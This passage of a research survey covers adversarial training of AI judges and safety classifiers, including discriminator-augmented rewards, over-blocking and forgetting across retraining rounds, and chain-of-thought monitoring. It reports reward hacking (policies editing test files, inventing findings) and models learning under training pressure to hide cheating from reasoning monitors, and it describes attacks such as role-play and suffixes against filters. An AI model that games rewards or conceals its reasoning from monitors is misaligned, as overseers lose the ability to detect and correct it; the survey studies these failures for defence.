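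Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, therefore compared text GANs with plain language models at many temperatures. They reused a test with which Yu and colleagues had shown that SeqGAN was better than ordinary training. In it, a small network with random weights stands in for the real world, so researchers can calculate exactly how probable each generated text is under that network. Lower scores mean more probable text.

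| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain language model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| Best of three later text GANs | 6.91 |
| Plain language model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Plain language model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The GANs beat the plain model only when it ran at its default temperature. The last row also shows a flaw in the test, since a model at a temperature near zero writes the same sentence every time and still gets the best score. Caccia and colleagues also measured variety, and lowered the temperature step by step to find every combination of quality and variety each model could reach. Plain language models did better than the GANs over the whole range, on both artificial data and news text. On news, a plain model at a temperature of 0.8 beat LeakGAN, the GAN with the best quality score, in both quality and variety.

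They set up the comparison to favor the GANs, building their own version from the best features of several published ones and trying 300 settings for it, but only a sixth as many for the plain model. The best GANs had the lowest learning rates and a lot of ordinary pretraining, so adversarial training had changed them least. The variety of the generator's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

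Those generators were small recurrent networks, and Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023), in *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, warn that the same conclusions may not hold for large language models. But when they used GPT-2, a bigger model, as the generator in an existing text GAN, it produced only the word "a" after two passes through the training data. The discriminator's reward for that word was too high, and GPT-2 was powerful enough to exploit the mistake fully.

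### A discriminator alongside a checkable reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a policy on answers that a program can check, for example by running tests on a piece of code. The policy may then learn to pass the check in ways that people dislike. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a discriminator trained on human answers to correct this. Their method is called VARL, for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. The policy's reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

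$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer and $\phi(y)$ is the part or summary of the answer that the discriminator gets to see. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. As in an ordinary GAN, the discriminator learns to give human answers a high probability and the policy's answers a low one. It trains only on the policy's correct answers, because its score for the others makes no difference.

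Suppose that the discriminator is optimal. Let $\rho(z)$ be how often human answers have the feature $z$ and $\pi(z)$ how often the policy's correct answers have it. The optimal discriminator outputs $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, as in any GAN, so the average reward is

$$\alpha\sum_z \pi(z)\,\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)} = \alpha\Big(\frac12-\frac14\,\Delta(\rho,\pi)\Big),\qquad \Delta(\rho,\pi)=\sum_z\frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)},$$

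where $\alpha$ is the share of answers that pass the check. $\Delta$ is a measure of distance called the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It is 0 when the policy's answers match the human ones and 2 when the two have nothing in common. Maximising the reward therefore raises the pass rate and reduces this distance.

Suppose a policy repairs faulty programs. People fix a bug with a small edit 90% of the time and rewrite the program 10% of the time, while the policy's correct fixes are 20% small edits and 80% rewrites. The optimal discriminator scores a small edit 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, and a rewrite 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. The divergence is 0.99, and the factor in brackets is about 0.25. If the policy learned to edit as people do, the factor would rise to 0.5, and the reward would double at the same pass rate.

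Damani and colleagues say that multiplying the two rewards makes correctness the main objective. That is true for a single answer, but a less accurate policy can earn a higher average reward. With the numbers above, a policy that passes 80% of checks and mostly rewrites programs earns 0.20 on average, while one that passes 50% and edits exactly as people do earns 0.25.

They also give two reasons for using the probability $D$ as the reward instead of its log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. First, with an optimal discriminator, the average log-odds are never positive. In the bug-fixing example they are about −1.4, so raising the pass rate from 60% to 80% would lower the total reward from −0.8 to −1.1. Second, log-odds are unbounded, which makes the gradient noisy.

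They tested VARL on three tasks:

- In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the size of the edits stayed close to that of human edits. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the policy rewrote programs from scratch even though its prompt told it not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small and did not improve accuracy.
- In story writing, the checkable reward was another language model's preference between the policy's story and a human one. The share of comparisons that the policy won, according to a different and stronger judge, rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the preference alone won slightly more, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones.
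- In a number puzzle that the policy can cheat at by editing the test file, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated about 1% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The last result is the most relevant to graders, because the discriminator made up for a check that the policy could fool. Cheating still earned less than solving the problem honestly, even though one in ten of the example answers contained the same cheat. If 96% of the policy's passing answers are cheats, an optimal discriminator gives a cheat $0.1/(0.1+0.96)$, or 0.09, and an honest solution 0.96. Cheating rose around the 30th training step and then fell almost to zero, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. The discriminator would have rewarded the cheat if most of the examples had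 contained it.

### A co-trained judge as the only reward

Many tasks have no check at all. Developers may have thousands of good answers but no program that can score a new one. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, train a policy on nothing but a judge's estimate of whether an answer is one of the reference answers. They call this Reinforced Adversarial Learning. The policy reasons in private before answering. The judge sees only the question and the final answer, and replies with one letter, A for "reference" or B for "generated". The reward is

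$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer has the required format}]\cdot D(x,y),\qquad D(x,y)=P(\text{A}\mid x,y).$$

If every answer has the right format and the judge is optimal, the average reward is $\tfrac12-\tfrac14\Delta$, which is the VARL formula with a pass rate of 1. The policy therefore gets closer to the references in every respect that the judge can detect. If all the references are correct, being wrong is one of the ways an answer can differ from them.

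To find out whether a judge learns this, Bou and colleagues chose three tasks whose answers a program can check, and used the checks only for testing. Scores run from 0 to 1, and on the code puzzle a well-formed program that fails the test gets 0.2. The smaller judge in each row is the same size as the policy.

| Task | Imitating the references | Exact check as reward | Smaller judge as reward | Larger judge as reward |
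|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| Writing code that combines given numbers to reach a target | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Working out a chemical formula from a molecule's structure | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 |

Surprisingly, a judge that never learns which answers are right can match an exact check. The leads in the first two rows are within the margin of error, and the runs with a judge lasted longer. In the chemistry task, the judge did better than the check. Bou and colleagues suggest that a strict check gives no guidance when all the policy's attempts at a question are wrong, whereas a judge can still score the closest attempt highest. But imitating the references worked best there, so reinforcement learning was the wrong method for this task.

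In an experiment on a task without a check, a policy with 32 billion parameters was trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge to write abstracts of grant proposals from their titles. Real abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health served as references. People who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD saw a real and a generated abstract with the same title and tried to pick the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time, give or take 9 points, so they did no better than chance. The error rate was 44% for the policy's abstracts before training, and between 21% and 37% for those of three leading commercial models. Five language model judges made fewer errors than people did, but their average error rate still rose to 35%, from at most 4% before the policy was trained.

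An abstract can be convincing without being good. The policy received only a title, so it invented the preliminary findings in its abstracts, and the judge rewarded them because real abstracts report such findings. As a next step, Bou and colleagues suggest giving both models real results.

They also tested a judge that doesn't change. They asked a policy for abstracts of research papers without naming a subject, and all the reference abstracts were biomedical. One policy trained against a fixed commercial model, which saw a real abstract next to each generated one and had been told that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The fixed judge had a weakness that it couldn't learn to correct. A policy trained with a judge that kept learning wrote almost only biomedical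 abstracts, on varied topics.

### When the judge gets too far ahead

If the judge learns much faster than the policy, its scores stop being useful. These methods compare several answers to the same question and reward each one according to how far its score is above the group's average. Suppose four answers score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.3, so the first answer gets a reward of +0.2. A much stronger judge recognises all four as generated and gives them 0.002, 0.001, 0.001 and 0, so the largest reward is only 0.001. Bou and colleagues divide each reward by the spread of the group's scores, which restores its size but also magnifies these tiny differences, whether or not they are meaningful.

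Both groups use a gate to prevent this. Damani and colleagues update the discriminator only if its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%. Bou and colleagues keep a running average of the judge's accuracy and skip the update when the average is above 90% for multiplication or 75% for the other tasks. In the grant experiment, each new batch had a weight of 5% in the average. If the average is 74.0% and the judge gets 95% of the next batch right, the new average is $0.95\times 74.0+0.05\times 95 = 75.05\%$, and the judge skips that update. After at most 50 skipped updates in a row, the judge is updated anyway, so that it keeps adapting to the policy. A gate also keeps the judge from ever being optimal, so the formula with the Vincze–Le Cam divergence describes training only approximately.

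Another way to stop the judge from dominating is to make it smaller. In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict how a meeting will continue, and kept its discriminator to 3 billion parameters partly for this reason. On Bou and colleagues' tasks, however, larger judges gave better results, and small ones stopped helping or did harm. A large judge that learns slowly may be the best combination, because it can notice more without getting too far ahead of the model it grades.

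### When the judge learns surface cues

A discriminator learns whatever most easily separates human texts from the policy's, which may have nothing to do with quality. Suppose human stories average 500 words and the policy's average 300. The discriminator learns that long stories are human, and the policy starts to pad its stories. Once they reach 700 words, the discriminator learns that short stories are human, and the policy shortens them. Damani and colleagues saw this happen when the discriminator read whole stories. It relied heavily on length, the policy's stories repeatedly grew and shrank, and they did worse with the preference judge than stories from a run where the discriminator couldn't see the length.

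They hid the cue by having another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and showing the discriminator only the summary. This requires developers to decide which features matter, and the policy won't learn to imitate the ones they leave out. Bou and colleagues take simpler precautions, such as removing line breaks and discarding badly formatted answers, which might contain traces of the policy's reasoning.

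Bou and colleagues argue that a capable judge gets past surface cues without further help. Once the policy's outputs match the typical length, the judge can no longer use length to tell the two sets apart and has to find something deeper. The arithmetic results support this, but the answers are numbers, which leave hardly any room for style. For the grant abstracts, the evidence comes from reading some of the outputs, where later abstracts connected hypotheses and experiments better.

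### When the two models go in circles

The policy and the judge can also keep changing without making progress. Suppose half of the reference articles open with a question and half with a statistic, and the policy always opens with a question. The best judge scores articles that open with a question $0.5/(0.5+1)$, or 0.33, and those that open with a statistic 1. The policy switches to statistics, the judge reverses its scores, and the policy switches back without ever learning to use both openings.

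Training the judge on old answers as well as new ones stops this cycle. If half of the generated articles in the judge's training data are from when the policy opened with questions and half are from when it opened with statistics, the judge gives both openings 0.5, and the policy gains nothing by switching. Damani and colleagues take half of the discriminator's generated examples from the policy's recent answers and half from a random sample of all earlier ones. In the grant experiment, Bou and colleagues mixed in answers from the last 500 batches. They also scored answers using a judge whose weights were a slowly changing average of its past weights, so that the reward couldn't reverse suddenly.

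The judge's accuracy on new grant abstracts still fell and recovered repeatedly. Its accuracy on old ones stayed high, so it could still detect the earlier tricks, and the outside judges found the policy's abstracts increasingly convincing. This looks like progress with setbacks rather than going in circles. But the rate at which the policy fooled the outside judges also fluctuated, so the result depended partly on when the researchers stopped training. Damani and colleagues say their engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

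### What is the judge worth after training?

If the policy learns to match the references, the best judge outputs 0.5 for every answer, as in an ideal GAN, so using it as a filter would block either everything or nothing. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) observed that a critic classifying single answers comes close to random guessing as the policy improves, which also makes training unstable. They stabilised training by letting the critic compare the policy's answer with an expert's and declare a tie if the two were equally good. But that critic can't be used as a filter, because a filter has no expert answer to compare with.

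Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues found the same limit when training a detector. After they trained GPT-2 on the human texts that the detector used as its reference, the detector could not learn to tell GPT-2's output from human text, even with correct labels for every text.

A judge with chance-level accuracy can still have learned something about quality. In the multiplication task, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved, but its scores continued to track how far an answer was from the correct one. Suppose the policy gets 95% of the products right. A correct product is identical to the reference, so no judge can tell where it came from. A judge that recognised every wrong product would be a perfect checker, but it would classify only 52.5% of a balanced set of policy answers and references correctly. This works only because the task has a single right answer and the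 references always give it. As the policy makes fewer mistakes, the judge also sees fewer wrong answers to learn from, unless the developers replay old ones.

For most uses as a filter, there are further problems:

- Like a GAN's discriminator, the judge can give any score to a text unlike those it trained on, such as one from a different model or from an attacker.
- The discriminator in VARL trains only on correct answers, so its score says nothing reliable about whether an answer is right.
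- The score depends on the policy that the judge trained against. Huang and colleagues warn against reading theirs as a calibrated measure of quality that holds for any policy.

Bou and colleagues note that developers can discard the judge after training, as they do with the discriminator of an image GAN. Prover-verifier games, however, produce a verifier that is still usable after training, because its labels come from known correct answers. A developer who wants both a good filter and a good policy needs such labels.

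Some newer methods train a model to write the grading criteria, which people can read and reuse. In *EvoLM* (2026), one model writes criteria for each question, and a judge uses them to score the policy's answers. The policy is trained on these scores, and the criteria writer is rewarded when its criteria rank pairs of the policy's answers correctly. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the policy and the criteria writer at every training step. It rewards criteria that separate the policy's better answers from its worse ones, so the criteria become more detailed as the policy improves. Readable criteria help people notice when a policy is being rewarded for the wrong thing. But the judge in *EvoLM* never changes, so the policy can still learn to exploit its errors.

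## What new errors does retraining cause?

A classifier stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so retraining it on new attacks also changes how it handles other inputs. When an attack gets past a retrained classifier, the error may be older than the retraining or caused by it. More rounds of attack and retraining should gradually remove the older errors, but if retraining keeps creating new ones, the developers have to change how they retrain.

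Developers can check whether retraining introduced an error by running earlier versions of the model on the same input. If an earlier version got it right, a later round of retraining introduced the error. This only works if they have kept every old version and every attack.

### A table of rounds

Suppose developers train a classifier to filter out bad messages (round 0), and attackers find 200 that get past it. The developers retrain on half of them to get the round 1 classifier, set the other half aside for testing, and repeat the process with the new classifier. After three retrainings, they run all four classifiers on all four test sets. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier lets through, using invented numbers.

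| Classifier | Attacks found against round 0 | Attacks found against round 1 | Attacks found against round 2 | Attacks found against round 3 | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 2% |
| Round 1 | 10% | 100% | 70% | 15% | 3% |
| Round 2 | 35% | 12% | 100% | 40% | 5% |
| Round 3 | 60% | 20% | 8% | 100% | 6% |

The 100% entries are uninformative because each set contains only attacks that got past that classifier. The entries just below them (10%, 12% and 8%) show that each retraining stopped about nine tenths of the attacks it targeted. A developer looking only at these numbers would think the loop was working well.

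The column for round 0 shows forgetting. The round 1 classifier let through 10% of those attacks, but the share then rose to 35% and 60%. If $m_{i,j}$ is the share of attack set $j$ that classifier $i$ lets through, the forgetting by round $i$ is

$$F_{i,j} = m_{i,j} - \min_{j<k\le i} m_{k,j},$$

which here is $60 - 10 = 50$ points.

Transfer is protection against attacks that a classifier never trained on. Of the attacks found against round 2, the round 0 classifier lets through 95% and the round 1 classifier 70%, so training on the first set of attacks reduced the success rate of a later set by 25 percentage points. The true benefit may be larger, because the attackers chose these messages to beat round 2, which was built from round 1 and probably shares some of its weaknesses.

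The column for round 3 shows cycling, because the attackers have gone back to a kind of message that fooled the original filter but that round 1 had learned to stop. Round 1 caught 85% of these attacks and the original (round 0) missed 95%, so comparing round 3 only with round 0 would wrongly suggest that training had not yet reached them. Redwood's cross-test of its injury classifiers avoids this mistake by including the earlier versions. All of them missed nearly all of the attacks on the final one, so retraining had neither introduced those errors nor undone an earlier fix.

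Such a table needs two more checks before anyone relies on it. With 100 test attacks in each set, the rise from 12% to 20% in the second column could be chance. Two classifiers trained on the same data from different random starting points also make somewhat different errors. If two such copies disagree on 8% of attacks, the fact that round 0 would have stopped 10% of the attacks on round 1 is weak evidence that retraining caused new errors.

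The last column matters as much as the others, since a filter that blocks everything would have perfect scores on every old attack.

### Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

Researchers first studied these side effects on images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs against attacks of three strengths. They trained one set only on attacked photographs and another on an equal mix of attacked and unaltered ones. An ordinary network classified 92.20% of unaltered photographs correctly but had almost no robustness.

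| Attacker's limit | Unaltered photographs, trained on the mix | Unaltered photographs, trained on attacks only | Attacked photographs, trained on the mix | Attacked photographs, trained on attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.13% | 89.64% | 69.10% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 88.27% | 86.54% | 55.60% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 84.72% | 79.57% | 37.56% | 41.93% |

With a perturbation limit of 8/255, training only on attacks lowered ordinary accuracy by 12.6 points. Training on a mix of attacks and ordinary examples recovered 5.2 of those points but lowered robustness by 4.4 points, so it mostly traded robustness for accuracy.

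Tsipras and colleagues also built an artificial problem in which the loss is unavoidable. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. One number in the input equals the label 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. Suppose another 10,000 numbers each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of +0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. The mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of these numbers by 0.06 toward the other label's average swaps the two averages, so a classifier that relies on these numbers is wrong 99.9% of the time.

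In general, if the strong number is right with probability $p$, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ this is $19\delta$, so 99% ordinary accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The 19 comes from inputs in which the strong number points to one class and the faint ones to the other. These make up 5% of ordinary inputs, where the faint numbers are right, and 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong number is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so if it follows the strong number, it classifies 19 more attacked inputs correctly for every additional ordinary input it gets wrong.

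The theorem holds even with unlimited data, but only for problems built this way. People recognise both altered and unaltered photographs, so a classifier that recognises both may well exist. Tsipras and colleagues answer that real networks may still rely on fragile cues, and that they lose accuracy when robust training stops them from using those cues. More data has since made this drop in accuracy much smaller. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard, trained on 300 million synthetic images, is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the ordinary network listed there.

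In text, vocabulary can be like the faint numbers. Swear words are a good sign of an offensive message in ordinary traffic, but an attacker can easily leave them out. The loss has varied a lot between experiments. Dinan's filter raised many more false alarms, while the loss was a point or less in *Adversarial NLI* and Redwood detected none. Miyato's film review classifier became more accurate, and Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar gain on images when they had few training examples.

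In the best-controlled experiment on text, a randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, training on questions written to fool a model usually made models better on other adversarial tests and worse on ordinary questions from other sources. The image networks instead became worse at the kind of data they had trained on. A safety filter could have both problems, since its users write about subjects that no training set covers.

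### Over-blocking

For a safety filter, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs mostly means blocking harmless messages. This can happen even if every training label is correct, because attacks share a style that the filter can learn to block.

Suppose that 2% of harmless messages and 2% of harmful ones in a filter's training data use role-play, so role-play doesn't help the filter tell them apart. Attackers then find that role-play works, and the developers add so many of these attacks that 40% of the harmful training messages use it. Role-play is now 20 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. A novelist writes a harmless role-play message that the old filter gave a 2% chance of being harmful, or odds of about 1 to 50. If the retrained filter treats role-play as a separate piece of evidence, it multiplies the odds by 20, which makes them 20 to 50, or about 29%. With a threshold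 of 25%, it makes a new error by blocking a message that the old filter let through.

The filter in *DARWIN* blocked many more innocent questions when Qi and colleagues left the disguised harmless prompts out of its training. The attack columns in a table of training rounds would show only improvement while these errors increased.

### Training for too long

Adversarial training can also make a network less robust if it continues for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images with longer training, or at least don't get worse. With adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images kept falling while the loss on attacked test images began to rise. The table gives the share of attacked test images that the networks got wrong.

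| Images and limit | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, errors on altered test images began to rise soon after the 100th pass through the training images, when the researchers reduced the size of the training steps. The attack computes new alterations on every pass, but the network keeps seeing the same underlying photographs and fits itself to them. The errors added by the end of training are new, because on balance the network had classified those test images correctly earlier.

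Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules for the step size, networks of different sizes, penalties on large weights, and several ways of varying the training images. None of these clearly beat early stopping, which means saving copies of the network during training and keeping the best one. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes gave a better network, but the results varied widely from one saved copy to the next.

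This finding cast doubt on several years of reported progress. The well-known method TRADES had a reported error of 43.4%, which looked like a clear advance over plain adversarial training. But plain adversarial training reached 43.2% when stopped at the right moment, and the error of TRADES rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end. They chose the best stopping points using the test images, which makes the errors look slightly lower than they should, and they recommend using a separate validation set instead.

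It is less clear whether text classifiers overfit in this way. In Adv-RM, too many adversarial pairs did harm, but Bukharin and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in the pairs, not to the length of training. In *DARWIN*, the filter did better against held-back attack strategies after 20 rounds than early on. Neither experiment is a direct test, because neither trained a text classifier on the same examples for more than 100 passes while tracking its performance on fresh attacks. A developer can easily check for the problem by testing every saved copy on attacks that were not used in training.

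### Protection against one kind of change

A network trained against small changes to every pixel value may remain weak against large changes to a few. Besides the 8/255 limit on each number, researchers often limit the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common total limit on CIFAR-10 is 128/255. An attacker who changes a single number by 100/255 stays within this total but exceeds the limit on each number. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 stays within the limit on each number, but the total is $8\sqrt{3072}/255 \approx 443/255$. Meeting one limit doesn't ensure meeting the other, so training under one gives no guarantee under the other.

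*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) describes this as overfitting to the type of change used in training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, extended the min-max formula so that training covers several types at once. If $\mathcal{S}_1,\dots,\mathcal{S}_n$ are the sets of changes that each type permits, one version is

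$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The developers run every attack on each image and train on the alteration that raises the loss most, so searching three types of attack takes about three times as long as searching one. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* proposes a version that needs less computation because it doesn't use all the types at every step, on the grounds that training only has to cover them all over its whole course.

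Text classifiers clearly show the same weakness. The detector trained on paraphrases still missed most texts with typos, and reward models that had learned to resist one kind of edit often failed against another. In most of these cases, retraining didn't create the errors. After training on suffixes, for instance, Fu's chatbots resisted rewording better than before, though much less well than they resisted suffixes. A developer who tests only with the training attack may wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust.

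Some retraining on text has made an existing weakness worse, though, as with the hidden triggers that grew stronger in some of Casper's runs.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer when an input changes slightly, so the classifier can wrongly keep its answer when a slight change alters the correct one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call inputs that exploit this invariance-based adversarial examples. They are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, which change the model's answer without changing the true class.

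Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers, but leading robust models kept giving the original label. Some of these models came with a mathematical proof that no change within a set limit could affect their answer, which guaranteed errors on these images. If image $x$ is a 3 and an image $x'$ within the limit is an 8, a model that gives both the same answer must be wrong about one of them. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples reduced accuracy on these images, so the defences partly caused the errors. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that standard datasets can cause the problem, because some features in them predict the label even under large changes, and a classifier can rely on those and ignore everything else.

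The risk of wrong labels is larger in text, where changing one word can change the correct label. "The car missed him" describes no injury, but "the car hit him" does. If a program swaps "missed" for "hit" and copies the old label, the new example would train an injury classifier to treat the two sentences alike.

Sinha's experiment with word-replacing attacks probably shows this effect. Training on TextFooler's examples, many of them mislabelled, made BERT much worse at handling the first round of human attacks. Wrong labels alone can't explain the drop, because the imitation method's examples had more of them and still helped. But TextFooler's mislabelled statements stayed close to the original wording while changing in meaning, and examples like that teach a classifier to overlook a decisive word. The experiment didn't test single-word reversals directly, so this is a guess.

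### Cheating out of the grader's sight

Errors can also move from one part of a model's output to another. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this chain of thought for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* showed that GPT-4o could catch the stronger model o3-mini cheating on programming tasks this way, and that reading the reasoning can work far better than looking only at actions and results.

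Punishing the policy whenever the monitor finds cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task gets an average reward of 0.4 and a shortcut gets 1, and the developers subtract 0.8 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A policy that mentions its shortcut now gets 0.2, which is less than it would get for an honest attempt, but one that takes the shortcut without mentioning it still gets 1. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding the monitor to the reward produced better agents while the optimisation was weak. Under strong optimisation, according to the summary of this line of work in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), models learn to hide their intent and keep cheating.

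Google measured what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, using a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

- words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- signs of cheating in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent;
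- the share of cheats that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise means that there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start, those the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that tracked the wording would have shown cheating falling by more than half. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention its cheating less often, but it doesn't show that the pressure caused the extra cheating, which may grow during training anyway.

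Anthropic has accidentally applied training pressure to its models' written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* credits Anthropic with reporting the accidents openly, but argues that a company that can't reliably prevent them can't expect others to trust its safety assessments.

Google's policy is to use what its monitors find to fix the training environments, and to avoid training directly against the monitors or using their output as a training signal. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes this policy and suggests that indirect pressure may still be making the reasoning harder to monitor. The same rule would suit filters and reward models, because if every detector is used in training, the developers have none left that the model hasn't learned to avoid.

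In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, had influenced it. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions where other hints pointed to wrong answers that would earn a high reward. Afterwards, it cheated without acknowledging the hint in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model that skipped the first stage and 99% for one trained to resist hints. The first model acknowledged the hints 94% of the time, so the method seems to work mainly by making cheating visible, and someone still has to act on it.

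### Remedies

Developers can prevent forgetting by replaying old attacks, which means keeping them in the training data for every later round. In *Adversarial NLI*, each round of training included all the earlier data, and BERT's accuracy on the round 1 attacks was 57.3% after two rounds and 57.2% after three. This is consistent with replay working, but there was no version trained on only the latest round, so the comparison doesn't show how much BERT would have forgotten without replay. The methods that train a judge alongside a policy also use replay to prevent forgetting. However, old attacks take up a growing share of the data. If each round adds 1,000 attacks and developers can train on only 5,000 at a time, each earlier set gets about 250 examples after 20 rounds.

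Replay does nothing for over-blocking, because the stored attacks are all harmful. Over-blocking can be reduced by adding matched harmless examples, which have the same style as the attacks but a different intent. In the role-play example, the developers would add role-play to 40% of the harmless training messages too, and the novelist's odds would return to 1 to 50. *DARWIN* gives the strongest evidence for any remedy in text. When Qi and colleagues removed only the matched examples, the pass rate on the harder innocent questions fell by 21 points, and the filter caught only slightly more harmful prompts. On images, mixing unaltered photographs into the training raised ordinary accuracy but lowered robustness by nearly as much. The text filter had a much better trade-off, probably because its harmless examples carried the same disguises as the attacks, so it had to classify by intent. Harmless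 examples that don't resemble the attacks help less, as Dinan found with small talk.

Some developers also retrain from scratch, returning to the original weights in every round and training on all the data collected so far. Kirchner's verifiers and Bukharin's reward models were both trained this way, and both became harder to fool. Starting again should prevent a classifier from carrying over behavior it learned from attacks that no longer matter. It also limits how often the classifier sees the oldest examples, which work on robust overfitting suggests is worthwhile. But neither group compared retraining from scratch with continuing to train the old model, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Retraining adds relatively little compute when the attack uses most of it. In Adv-RM, for example, the adversary takes six times as much compute as the new reward model. A classifier that starts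 again also loses everything it learned in earlier rounds, so developers need to have kept the old attacks to train it on them again.

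## Does more computing power favour the attacker or the defender?

Developers use computing power to attack and retrain a classifier, or to train a larger one, and attackers use it to run longer searches. As computing gets cheaper, both sides can use more of it, so a classifier that resists an attack today may fail against the same attack run for ten times as many steps. In the main experiment on text classifiers, attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computing power, but the attackers' advantage shrank as the models got larger.

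### Does a larger model resist attacks better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran this experiment in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia, a family of ten language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so the models differ mainly in size. They gave each model a new output layer that chooses between two classes and trained it on 20,000 examples per task. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers repeated part of the work on Qwen2.5, a more capable family, using models with up to 14 billion parameters.

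The six tasks were spotting spam emails, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. The attacker could only insert a short string of tokens. In the last two tasks the string can't change the correct label, because the prompt tells the classifier to ignore anything after the password or word. For the other four tasks, the researchers checked a sample by hand.

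Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. The greedy coordinate gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia classifier on nearly every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word length task, size made no visible difference.

Commercial models also show no trend with size. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the 2-billion-parameter version of the safety filter ShieldGemma classified 62.4% of prompts correctly, and the 9-billion version 54.7%. In the prompt injection tests of *INFUSE* (2026), 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

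Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 chatbots got steadily better with size at refusing harmful requests under attack. They attribute this to the chatbots' safety training, from which larger models seem to learn more per example.

### The cost of adversarial training at each size

Their training loop repeats three steps:

1. Attack 200 training messages, using the current classifier as the target, and add the results to a pool.
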